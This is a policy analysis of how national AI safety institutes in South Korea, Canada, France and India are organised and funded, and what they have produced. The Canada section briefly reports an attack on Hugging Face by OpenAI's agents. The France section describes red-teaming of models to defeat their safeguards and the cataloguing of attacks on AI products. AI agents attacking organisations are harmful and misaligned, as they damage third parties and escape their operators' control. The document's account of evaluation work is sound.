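ETRI develops the kind of technology that the institute tests. Its new president, Park Se-woong, took office in May 2026 and listed safe artificial general intelligence, "sovereign" AI and AI that runs on personal devices among his priorities, according to 머니투데이's *박세웅 ETRI 신임 원장 "국가 지능화 혁신 위한 엔진 될 것" 포부* (2026). An evaluator attached to such a laboratory could be tempted to judge its colleagues' models leniently or to choose tests that favour those models. Even if the evaluator were impartial, a foreign developer might hesitate to give an unreleased model to an organisation that builds its own.

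The usual argument for housing the Korean institute inside ETRI, which also develops AI, is that people who build AI know best how it fails. Britain's institute hires from AI companies for the same reason. The Korean institute also has its own director and is based in Pangyo, more than 100 kilometres from ETRI's headquarters, so its staff do not work alongside ETRI's developers. The separate director and location are reasonable safeguards against casual influence, but they protect less against pressure over budgets or appointments. Lee Jeong-heon's proposal therefore deserves attention even from people who trust the current staff.

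The science ministry's conflict of interest is more serious than ETRI's. The ministry oversees ETRI and runs the national model project, in which Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research reached the latest stage. Its vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, has presented powerful Korean models as a matter of national security and economic sovereignty. The institute tests the safety of those models. A harsh result would embarrass the ministry, which pays for the tests, but ETRI would have much less to lose. Moving the institute out of ETRI but leaving it under the ministry would therefore remove the smaller conflict and leave the larger one in place.

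Singapore has a milder version of the same difficulty. IMDA helped fund the Digital Trust Centre and backs SEA-LION, a family of language models for South-East Asian languages. But a separate programme, AI Singapore, develops those models at a different university, and academics are used to publishing results their funders dislike. The centre's researchers would probably find it easier than ministry employees would to report a flaw in a national model.

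This matters more for South Korea because it hopes to act as a third-party evaluator if the United States and China cannot inspect each other's systems, an ambition described in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (Kim Dong-won (김), 2026). Both countries would want to know that the evaluator had no stake in the outcome, but South Korea's government is proud of ranking third behind them in AI models. It could address this concern most convincingly by publishing the institute's results for named Korean models, including the bad ones.

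## Canada: a government office that funds research through partners

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute has committed more than half of its original budget to scientists outside government. François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, launched it on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. An office in the innovation ministry coordinates the work, and partner organisations do much of the research, an arrangement similar to India's hub-and-spoke structure.

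According to the business news site The Logic, Champagne first showed interest in creating such an institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Canada's April 2024 budget funded it. At the launch, a senior official said the institute's mandate included testing models, but the government had not decided which risks to check or whether to test systems before their release.

### Three parts and their money

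The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes the institute's structure. An office in the federal innovation department oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, funds projects that scientists propose themselves. It is a charity that already ran the national AI research strategy and works with Canada's three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The National Research Council, a federal research organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses, such as work on cybersecurity or with other countries' institutes.

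CIFAR receives C$27 million under an agreement that runs from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. That leaves C$23 million for the office and the National Research Council, but the government does not explain in its main accounts of the institute how the two divide it. The department expects the CIFAR money to produce new knowledge, trained researchers, collaboration and information that policymakers can use, but it does not list tests of particular models among the expected results.

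Two academics, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, direct the CIFAR programme, guided by a council with members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and the three AI institutes. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) named an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as the first guide to priorities. The directors narrowed the priorities somewhat. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reports that they would begin with known and emerging risks and address later the possibility that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten human survival.

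The National Research Council's work is less visible. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister to use in Parliament, reports 13 government-directed projects on subjects such as deepfake detection, robot safety and the risks of autonomous agents. Some develop benchmarks and evaluations for AI models, which is the research closest to what Britain's institute does.

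### From a call for proposals to a result

On 30 July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that it would join Britain in funding research on AI alignment. Researchers had until 10 September to apply for up to £1 million per project from an international fund of more than £15 million. Canada's institute would contribute up to C$1 million to the fund through CIFAR. On 19 February 2026 Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, announced four Canadian projects with up to C$165,000 a year each.

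Selection therefore took more than five months after the deadline. A one-year project that began on the day of the announcement would finish in February 2027, almost 19 months after the government announced the partnership. Its papers might still have to pass peer review after that.

CIFAR's other grants have moved at a similar pace. It announced its first ten "Catalyst" projects on 4 June 2025, nearly seven months after the institute's launch. Each received C$100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, 2025). A second round, for researchers in the social sciences and humanities, opened in October 2025 (CIFAR, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, 2025) and led to eight awards in March 2026.

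In CIPHER, one of the first ten projects, Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are combining AI with human experts to detect foreign interference in politics. They plan to give the tool to civil society organisations around the world. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that it was still in development in January 2026. That is reasonable seven months into a one-year grant, and it gives some idea of how long a government can expect to wait for a usable tool.

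Other projects could make future evaluations faster. Gauthier Gidel at Mila proposed an automated way to find weaknesses in language models, based on methods used to attack image-recognition systems. If it works, a tester could run it on each new model in far less time than it took to develop. The grant timetable is therefore a poor measure of how long a test takes to run, but it shows how long a country without ready-made tests may wait for them.

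### What Canada's institute has published

Canada's institute has published more about how to study and evaluate AI than about particular models.

| Output | Date | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing results and an inventory of risk assessment tools, with the international network | February 2025 | Joint tests and a reference list |
| Research agenda on synthetic content, led with Australia | July 2025 | A plan for research on AI-generated text, images and sound |
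| Vector Institute study of 11 leading models | By January 2026 | Tests of reliability and accuracy; the institute's part is unclear |
| *What information should AI evaluators share?* | July 2026 | Guidance on reporting evaluations |

The first of these came three months after the launch, as part of a shared exercise. Britain's first results took longer, but its institute had to produce them on its own. Canada also contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to the network's multilingual evaluations.

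The Vector study comes closest on the list to a Canadian test of the leading models, but it may not be one of the Canadian institute's projects. Davidson presents it as one of the projects funded in 2025, but CIFAR's total for that year is 12, which matches the ten Catalyst grants and two longer-term research networks, and the study is not among them. Vector may have paid for it in another way.

Research papers are harder to count because grant holders normally publish under their own names and those of their universities. Davidson's review of the programme's first year lists more than 55 experts, 12 projects and C$2.4 million in grants, but gives no number of papers. In July 2026, the institute's web page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), listed no test of a named model that the institute had carried out alone.

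### Can research grants do the work of evaluation?

Much of the argument for paying outside scientists rests on a conflict of interest at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. In *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the department says the government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and promises to help Canadian AI companies grow. Canada's institute has signed a memorandum on safety research and testing with one of those companies, the language model developer Cohere. A civil servant who found a serious flaw in a Cohere model would be bringing bad news to a department that wants the company to succeed. A professor has less to lose by publishing the finding, and other scientists can check the work. CIFAR also acts as an intermediary between the minister and the researchers. In its announcement of the March 2026 awards, it calls its programme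 the institute's "independent scientific research engine".

This independence is partial. The department pays for the programme and oversees the research agenda, and the National Research Council, a federal body, has a seat on the council that guides it. Canada's AI research community is also small, so outsiders need to know how the council handles applications from its members' colleagues. For example, Bengio led the report that shaped the programme's first priorities, founded Mila, which is represented on the council, and received one of the first ten grants. There is no evidence that he influenced the decision, and it would have been odd to leave out the country's best-known AI safety researcher.

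Independence also doesn't help scientists get access to unreleased models. A developer that hesitates to share a model with a government is unlikely to send it to several university laboratories. Singapore's university centre at least gives developers a single institution to deal with, while Canada's grant holders are scattered across the country. Without special access, the Canadian researchers can study only public models. Their findings can help people choose a system but come too late to influence its release.

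The objection about urgent questions is stronger still. Suppose a minister wants to know this week whether a new model could help someone attack hospital networks. The scientists in CIFAR's programme chose their own subjects and have no duty to set them aside, and a new call for proposals would take months. Britain's institute, by contrast, published its findings on Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement.

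Canada's structure partly addresses this problem, because the government can direct the National Research Council's projects. But there is no public example of the council testing a new frontier model at short notice, and it could not have tested Mythos Preview without access. After Anthropic limited the model to selected partners, The Logic reported that no Canadian department or company was yet among them. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, would not say whether he had asked for access. Even if Canada had had access, grants could only have helped to build the tests, and someone else would have had to run them.

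### The incidents of 2026

Canada's institute had its clearest role after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an attacker killed eight people, six of them children, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had earlier banned the attacker from ChatGPT because of worrying conversations, but the attacker got around the ban with a second account. OpenAI had not told the police about the conversations.

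Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March. Altman agreed to set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and to review cases the company had flagged, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that Solomon asked experts from Canada's institute to assess the company's new safety protocols. On 10 April, Solomon said the institute had access to all the protocols and was writing a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

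A minister can put an urgent question to Canada's institute, but in this case the institute got access only two months after the attack. The question was mainly about a company's procedures for deciding when to ban a user, when to call the police and what to do about people in distress. The government had said it would also ask the institute to examine OpenAI's model, but it is unclear how far that went. The government does not appear to have published the report. Under its own guidance on openness, the institute could publish at least a summary that leaves out details that would help users avoid detection.

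The institute was much less prominent in Canada's response to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Solomon said in September that he had discussed the incident with Altman and with other governments. He and Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a global "technology stability board". Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that the board would evaluate models before their release. Solomon gave Canada's institute no public role in the response. When an interviewer asked whether AI threatens human existence, he did cite the institute's funding as an example of action the government had already taken (CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026)).

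Around the end of November, attackers hit federal government systems. The attack affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents in an online system for export controls, and the government said the attackers had used AI. On 3 December Solomon announced C$2 million for Canada's institute to research cyber defences, the security of AI agents and earlier detection of threats, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). He declined to discuss the investigation, so it is not known whether the institute took part. The money may help against later attacks, but research funding is a slow response to a problem Solomon called urgent.

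### Funding and mandate since 2025

The government has almost certainly extended the institute's funding. The national strategy that Carney launched on 4 June 2026 commits C$50 million to "expand the capabilities" of the institute. This appears to be in addition to the original C$50 million, and would bring the total to C$100 million. The strategy gives no period for this spending, so the annual increase is unknown. The C$2 million announced in December may be part of the same commitment.

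The new money for the institute is a third of Canada's investment in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is developing a form of AI meant to be trustworthy from the start. Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* puts that investment at C$150 million. If LawZero succeeds, the institute may have to evaluate a system that the Canadian government helped fund.

The institute's mandate changed little during the political changes of 2025. Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau in March, and in May he made Solomon the country's first AI minister. The Government of Canada's 2024 briefing, *Question Period Note*, and the briefing prepared for Solomon a year later describe the same office in the same department, with CIFAR and the National Research Council running the same two streams of research. In June, CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as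 global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025) noted that governments were shifting their attention to the use of AI. But Canada had already linked safety to adoption when it launched the institute, and CIFAR's programme directors had done the same a month before Carney took office.

The 2026 strategy changed the emphasis more than the change of prime minister did. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised that the expanded institute would carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". Testing was already in the institute's mandate, but the government has now promised money for it and given the public reason to expect published results.

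The institute's legal position is still weak. The government launched it alongside a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which never became law, and neither the launch announcement nor Solomon's briefing cites a statute establishing it. A future government could probably close the office without asking Parliament. CIFAR's researchers have somewhat more protection, because a signed agreement covers their programme until March 2029.

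## France: four existing bodies working as one institute

The National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) is a shared programme of four existing public bodies, each of which keeps its own staff, budget and head. Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, announced it on 31 January 2025, a few days before an international AI summit in Paris. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) explains that the government wanted to bring together the main French specialists without creating a new legal structure. INESIA does not appear to have a budget or director of its own. Canada's institute also relies on partners, but it has a central office and a budget to pay them.

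### Two steering administrations

The Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) lead INESIA, according to LNE (2025), one of the four members. The SGDSN coordinates security policy for the prime minister, and the DGE is the part of the economy ministry that deals with industry.

The SGDSN has direct authority over only one member, the cyber security agency ANSSI. Inria and LNE have their own chief executives, and the DGE has no authority over ANSSI. If the members disagreed about a finding, the SGDSN and the DGE would have to negotiate or take the matter to the prime minister.

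The SGDSN gives INESIA a possible route to the top of government. It prepares France's defence councils, the closed meetings in which the president decides matters such as nuclear deterrence. In October 2026, Emmanuel Macron devoted one to AI (Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*). The next month he invited researchers and companies to the Élysée to discuss AI security, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). It is not publicly known whether INESIA's work influenced either meeting.

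### What each member can do

ANSSI defends the state's computer systems and certifies security products. Its *Rapport d’activité 2025* lists 658 staff and a budget of €44.2 million excluding pay. About 87% of the staff are on contracts and 10% are career civil servants, which probably makes it easier to recruit specialists. ANSSI also sees real attacks, and confirmed 1,366 successful ones in 2025.

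Inria is the national research institute for computer science. Its researchers can develop new tests, and because it coordinates the research part of France's AI strategy, it can also involve universities.

LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory, says it has carried out more than 1,500 AI evaluations over more than 15 years, on language, image and robotics systems. Its record is much longer than that of any of the new institutes, but most of the systems it tested must have been far simpler than today's leading models. The record is evidence of skill in designing fair tests, but it is little help in judging whether LNE can find dangerous abilities in a new model.

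PEReN, a team of digital specialists at the economy ministry, gives regulators technical help. It has worked with an Inria project that studies how large online platforms set prices and rank offers.

Part of INESIA grew out of an agreement that Inria and LNE signed in May 2024 to create an "AI Evaluation" programme. LNE listed three objectives: research on security risks and on methods for evaluating general-purpose models, new tests and test facilities for companies and administrations, and a recurring international campaign to certify how well such models perform. INESIA has similar official missions, which are to evaluate performance, secure advanced models and support regulation. ANSSI and PEReN added security expertise and a direct connection to regulators.

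In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, who directs its AI programme, said Inria had worked on evaluation with the institute's other three members for over a year before the launch, and had signed agreements with each of them years earlier.

### An illustration: testing one model for cyber risk

The following case is hypothetical, since INESIA is not publicly known to have run such a test. Suppose a developer offers France a language model before its release, and the government wants to know whether the model could help someone break into a water company's network. The members might divide the work like this:

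| Member | Likely share of the work |
|---|---|
| ANSSI | Chooses realistic attacks, builds a practice network and judges how serious a successful attack would be |
| Inria | Finds ways to get the model's best performance and to defeat its safeguards |
| LNE | Sets the number of attempts and the scoring rules, and calculates the uncertainty of the result |
| PEReN | Builds software to run and record the attempts, and explains the findings to regulators |

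INESIA has no legal personality, so before any testing began, one member would have to sign the confidentiality agreement and get permission to share the model with the others, or each member would need its own agreement. The developer would also want to know who in the four organisations could see the model. Japan's institute has complained that its partners' different information rules slow it down, and INESIA's members could well have the same problem.

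ANSSI would probably sign the final report, with the others co-signing. The members did this for a joint analysis of cyber risks to AI systems in February 2025. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025) describes that analysis as led by ANSSI, with experts from Inria, LNE, PEReN, the data protection authority (CNIL) and the defence ministry's AI agency. Nineteen foreign partners also signed it, according to ANSSI.

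INESIA's members can agree more easily on a general analysis of risks than on a damaging result about a named company's model. ANSSI might want to keep the details of such a result secret while Inria's researchers want to publish them, and INESIA has no head who could decide between them.

### The 2026–27 programme

INESIA published its first full work programme about a year after its launch. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026) describes eleven projects, divided among three themes and a group that supports them all.

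One of the four projects on regulation will provide testing tools to the national authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act. In another, the DGE will brief the members every three months on changes to how the Act applies. A third is an open-source library for checking how well software detects AI-generated text, images, sound and video. ANSSI and PEReN are responsible for the library, with help from VIGINUM, the SGDSN's service for countering foreign interference online.

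The fourth, SEPIA, is the most developed. ANSSI has led it since 2025, working with Inria, LNE, the defence ministry's AI agency and specialised security laboratories. They are cataloguing known attacks on AI products and the available defences. They will then design evaluations and penetration tests (attempts to break into the product) for outside auditors to carry out. SEPIA therefore mainly concerns whether attackers could compromise an AI product, whereas Britain's test of Mythos Preview examined what attackers could do *with* a model.

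INESIA addresses that second question under the theme of systemic risks. Its members plan to identify useful research, assess ways to reduce risks and build test datasets, first for models and then for agents. LeMagIT observes that outsiders mostly have to accept developers' own assessments of the gravest risks, such as offensive hacking and biological weapons. INESIA wants to provide a counterweight to those assessments, but at the start of 2026 it was still planning the kind of datasets that Britain's institute had been using for two years.

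The remaining theme, performance and reliability, consists of open competitions on particular evaluation tasks, but the details are still to be settled. The support group is to organise annual scientific meetings and build shared software and hardware for testing. LeMagIT found no public delivery date for any of the most important results.

### Outputs and money to late 2026

Most of the results so far have appeared under the members' names:

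| Output | Date | Published or supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of cyber risks to AI systems | February 2025 | ANSSI, with the other members and outside partners |
| Cyber security datasets for an international joint test | By early 2025 | France |
| Work programme for 2026–27 | Early 2026 | INESIA |
| Research programme on AI evaluation | September 2026 | Inria |
| Opinion on AI advances and cryptography | Late 2026 | ANSSI |

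The datasets went to a multilingual exercise led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, according to InDiplomacy (2025). Inria also planned a public ranking of models on French-language tasks, some based on questions from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam. Its partners included LNE, the AI company Hugging Face and the national supercomputing organisation. A ranking like this helps French businesses choose a model but doesn't test models for safety.

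Of the items in the table, only the work programme carries INESIA's name. The table may understate the institute's contribution, since members could be using what they learned together in work they publish separately. But 22 months after its launch, INESIA is not known to have published a detailed safety evaluation of a named frontier model. Britain's institute published its first technical results in less than a third of that time.

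Inria has the most clearly identified funding for evaluation. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports that Inria launched a research programme with €13.5 million from France 2030, the national investment plan. That total is less than a fifth of what Britain's institute reportedly receives in a single year. The programme has the same name as one Inria and LNE announced in May 2024. If they are the same programme, the launch came 28 months after the agreement.

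France 2030 also funds INESIA itself, but the amount is not public. Funding from such a plan is not very secure. The Cour des comptes (2025), the national audit court, found that the priorities, budget and timetable of the AI strategy's second phase had changed greatly because public finances were tight and the government wanted to shift money towards generative AI.

### Technical help for AI Act regulators

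Unlike most of the other institutes, INESIA has regulators to serve. Le Voyer said it would develop tests for the whole range of AI systems covered by the AI Act's technical requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and cyber security. These systems include products much less advanced than the leading language models.

In September 2025 the government published a draft scheme that divided enforcement among many existing authorities. For example, CNIL would supervise AI used in recruitment, the medicines agency would supervise medical devices, and other offices would handle lifts and cable cars. The consumer protection directorate would coordinate their daily work, while the DGE would coordinate strategy and represent France on the European AI Board.

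An office that inspects lifts is unlikely to have its own AI testers, so the draft made ANSSI and PEReN a shared source of technical expertise for all the authorities when they check AI systems' compliance with the law. For example, ANSSI could test whether a system resists attack, while PEReN examined how its algorithm behaves. The authorities would still make the legal decisions. This is a sensible use of scarce specialists, and probably cheaper than building a small AI team in every office.

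The government made this support subject to Parliament's approval, and it is unclear whether Parliament has since approved it. LeMagIT wrote in early 2026 that the government had designated at least 16 authorities in September 2025, and INESIA planned its testing tools on that basis. But being named in the government's scheme does not by itself give an authority the legal power to inspect a company's system.

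The EU has also delayed its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even if INESIA's tools are late, they may still be ready before most regulators need them.

Work for regulators could draw staff away from studying frontier models, which the EU AI Office supervises. ANSSI has the most competing duties. A separate cyber security bill would extend security obligations from 6 sectors to 18, covering about 15,000 organisations, and ANSSI would check that thousands of companies comply. Legislators removed the bill from the agenda the day before a debate planned for 7 October 2026, so ANSSI does not yet have the extra work, but it has not gained many extra staff either. La Lettre's *Cyber : le compte-gouttes des créations de postes* (2026) reported in December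 that the government was struggling to strengthen the state's cyber services, despite a series of serious intrusions that year.

### What the network gains and loses

The arrangement let France join the international network at little visible cost. A new institute would have had to find offices, hire a director and compete for the few specialists that ANSSI and Inria already employ. It would also have had to earn a reputation, whereas foreign cyber agencies already trusted ANSSI enough to sign its risk analysis.

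The institute's members could continue their existing work from the first day, but they took a year to publish a common programme. ANSSI was still checking SEPIA's approach in August 2026, when it advertised for a contractor to review the method it planned to use in future evaluations (La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026)). Seeking a second opinion before testing real products is good practice, but the tender also suggests that the main evaluations had not yet begun.

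ANSSI can move quickly when it acts alone. It says its late-2026 opinion on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, responded to AI research published only days earlier. Joint work is slower, probably more because the four bodies have no common team than because they lack talent.

Legal personality may matter less than having a director and a single department to act for the institute. Britain's AI Security Institute has these but no legal personality, whereas INESIA's members would have to agree on who signs each contract and who answers to Parliament. If the 2026–27 programme fails, Parliament could reasonably question the heads of all four members and both steering administrations, and each could blame the others.

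The members bring their own interests as well as their reputations. LNE offers companies help meeting the AI Act's requirements, so it could end up helping regulators examine its own customers. The DGE promotes French industry. The SGDSN has less reason to protect a company's sales but more reason to keep findings secret.

Bruno Sportisse, Inria's chief executive, thinks technical credibility gets evaluators access to models. In Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence* (2026), he argued that developers will want to talk to evaluators with their own test benches, and that research must now move quickly. He acknowledged that evaluation depends on what developers agree to share, such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Good tests should help, but Britain's institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 despite having excellent ones.

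### Easy to dissolve, hard to damage?

A French government could easily end INESIA, which has no statute to repeal and no staff to dismiss. Its four members could stop meeting, and few people would need to defend it to keep their jobs.

The expertise would survive, however. Inria, LNE, PEReN and ANSSI worked together before INESIA existed, and they would keep their staff and agreements. France would mainly lose the common programme and an obvious partner for other countries' institutes.

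The network also makes some kinds of interference harder. INESIA has no director for a government to remove, as the White House removed the American centre's, and a government would have to silence four organisations to suppress its findings. The protection is weaker for ANSSI, a service of the prime minister, who could probably stop it from publishing with a single instruction. ANSSI would also lead on the cyber findings that a government might most want to hide. Inria's researchers would be harder to keep quiet, though they might not have seen the secret parts of the evidence.

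Neglect is more likely than an attack to weaken INESIA. If ANSSI faced many serious incidents in one month, it could move its AI testers to incident response, which is its main job, and nobody at INESIA could order them back.

INESIA has already outlasted one change of minister, from Chappaz to Anne Le Hénanff, who presented the work programme. The presidential election in spring 2027 will be a harder test. Sportisse expects the candidates to say much the same about AI's importance, and says he cares more about how they would carry out their plans. The work programme ends in December 2027, and a new government with little interest in INESIA could choose not to adopt another.

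## India: a central hub with partner institutions

India's electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025. Under his hub-and-spoke plan, a central office would give technical work to universities, companies and research bodies around the country. In October 2026, a senior official still spoke of the institute's formal creation as a future event. India's case is therefore useful evidence about the design and the difficulty of starting such a body, but very little can be learned from it about how well one tests models.

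### The debate before the launch

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, India joined a ministerial statement supporting AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research organisation, saw this as a sign of political interest in creating an Indian one. A second Carnegie Endowment essay (2024), published around September, found experts, officials and companies divided over the idea. Supporters thought an Indian institute could be a bridge between the richer North and the poorer South. They said access to computing power mattered at least as much as the safety risks that preoccupied Britain and the United States.

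Other officials and industry representatives were unsure what purpose the institute would serve, and asked whether it would become yet another regulatory bureaucracy. The worry about regulation was easy to answer, since the British and American institutes had no regulatory powers either, but the government was still working out the institute's purpose in 2026.

On 20 December 2024 the government told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024), that it had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies on the institute's scope and operating model. The design that Vaishnaw announced six weeks later included something each camp wanted. Outside organisations would do much of the work, as in a consortium, and would base it on Indian data, languages and social conditions.

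### A programme inside a government company

The institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore (about 104 billion) rupees. The Mission arranges cheap computing power, gathers data, trains people and funds Indian AI models. "Safe and Trusted AI" is one of its seven parts.

According to Digital India Corporation (2026), the ministry runs the Mission through IndiaAI, a division it created within the corporation. The corporation is a not-for-profit company that the ministry set up to develop and deploy digital technology, according to an earlier job advertisement (Digital India Corporation, 2023).

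As a company with its own legal personality, the Digital India Corporation could presumably sign a confidentiality agreement with a developer and hire testers on contract without waiting for a new law. France's network has no such body of its own. But the Digital India Corporation answers to the ministry, and a contract gives an institute's director little protection against a minister who dislikes a finding.

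The Mission also has a stake in some of the systems the institute would test. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announces the institute alongside a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. South Korea's science ministry has the same conflict of interest.

### What partners sign up to

IndiaAI invited organisations to become partners on 9 May 2025 and later extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July. The call, published by IndiaAI, sets out most of the arrangement:

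| Question | Terms of the call |
|---|---|
| Who may apply? | Universities, research institutes, autonomous public bodies, government agencies, startups, companies and trusts |
| What must a partner set up? | A dedicated "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" |
| Who decides what it works on? | The institute, mainly according to the partner's expertise and the areas it offered to support |
| Who pays? | The government, through a grant-in-aid with its own terms |
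| Who owns the results? | The call's web page does not state this |

A cell is a unit inside the partner organisation that does work the institute assigns. A university would employ and house the researchers, but IndiaAI would treat them as part of the institute's "decentralised capacity". The institute could also change a partner's tasks as needs changed.

On paper, this gives India's hub more control than Canada has over the scientists it funds through CIFAR, who propose their own projects. If a new kind of cyber-attack appeared, the Indian institute could ask a cell with the right skills to study it. Whether the cell could drop its other work would depend on the grant terms and how many staff it could spare.

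Each organisation could submit only one proposal, though IndiaAI encouraged joint applications. A large technical university therefore had to choose one department's proposal or combine several into one. The rule probably reduced the number of applications that the hub's small staff had to read.

Ownership of test questions and tools affects the tests themselves. A university that owned a set of questions might publish them, and developers could then train their models on the answers. A company that owned a testing tool might charge the institute to use it once the grant ended. The institute could avoid both problems by keeping a permanent right to use everything its cells make and by deciding which test questions stay secret.

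### From a call for proposals to a deepfake detector

IndiaAI began funding safety projects before it planned partner cells. The first round funded eight projects, on subjects including machine unlearning (removing particular information from a trained model), explaining a model's decisions, reducing bias and auditing algorithms.

The second round opened on 10 December 2024, seven weeks before Vaishnaw announced the institute. IndiaAI asked for work on five themes, including tools to detect deepfakes (convincing fake images, recordings or videos). According to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*, IndiaAI received more than 400 proposals and a committee of specialists chose five. At least one covers deepfake detection and forensic analysis, and others cover bias auditing and security tests for generative AI.

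A deepfake project thus went from an official theme to a proposal, a committee's review and a place on the list of winners. There is no record of a finished detector, a test of its accuracy, or a police force or newsroom that uses it. The same is true of the bias and security projects, so none of the projects is yet evidence that the hub-and-spoke structure produces usable results.

Even a successful detector would do little to evaluate frontier models. It would help people recognise fake material, but a minister could not use it to find out what a new model can do. The bias and security projects are more relevant to evaluating models. A security-testing tool could become part of a standard examination for new models if someone at the hub were responsible for running it.

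In October 2026, Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, said that 13 projects were in place under the Safe and Trusted part of the programme (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). That number equals the eight from the first round plus the five from the second. If these are the same 13, the partner call of May 2025 had added no projects in 17 months. Shrivastava said the Mission intended to add more once the institute was formally constituted.

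### What the government wants it to do

The fullest public statement of the institute's tasks is in *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which a committee drafted for the ministry. It came out about nine months after the institute was announced. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage. It wanted existing regulators to govern AI use in their own fields, with technical support from the institute.

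For example, the central bank might ask the institute how to test a loan model for bias against women. The institute could supply a method and perhaps run the test, but the central bank's regulators would decide whether the lender had broken a rule. This division of labour largely addresses the long-standing concern about creating a new regulator.

PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary by the government's press office, lists the tasks recommended for the institute. It would do research and draft standards, along with the metrics, test methods and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) needed to apply them. It would also cooperate with foreign and Indian standards bodies and give technical guidance to regulators and companies. The committee asked the government to provide "adequate resources" for this work, but the summary does not give an amount.

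In January 2026 the Principal Scientific Adviser's office proposed a larger role for the institute. Zee News' *India proposes Techno-Legal framework for AI governance to balance innovation and risk* describes a white paper in which the institute would be the primary centre for testing AI systems in every sector and would produce "compliance reviews" as well as risk assessments. Compliance reviews are closer to regulation than anything on the press office's list, and companies that feared another regulator would have reason to ask what would happen to a system that failed a review.

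The press office issued its summary on 15 February 2026, for the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The first new institutions, created in April, were committees. According to ThePrint's *India’s AI group is a coordination committee dressed up as a governance* (2026), the ministry created the AI Governance and Economic Group on 13 April with a one-page memorandum. The article is an opinion piece that argues for a council with real authority, chaired by the prime minister.

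Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* lists the Principal Scientific Adviser, the chief economic adviser and the heads of several departments among the group's members. A separate Technology and Policy Expert Committee, led by the IT ministry's most senior civil servant, advises the group. Its members include academics from two Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) and representatives of technology industry associations.

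Mint's *AI governance* (2026) reasonably counts both bodies as progress on the guidelines. They were the easy part to create because their members already had jobs elsewhere. The expert committee is supposed to assess emerging AI capabilities, but a committee can't simulate a cyber-attack or compare a model's answers in Hindi and Tamil. Until India has testers, its advisers will have to rely on evidence from developers, academics and foreign institutes.

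The gap will matter more if India adopts new rules. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw promised in October to consult on AI regulation, including safety and security. He expected industry to carry out much of it. A company can test its own systems, but without the institute the government will have few ways to check the results.

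### The institute in late 2026

Official descriptions of the institute contradict each other. According to the foreword to the November 2025 guidelines, the Mission "has instituted" it. In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already working on AI safety and connecting people through its hub-and-spoke model.

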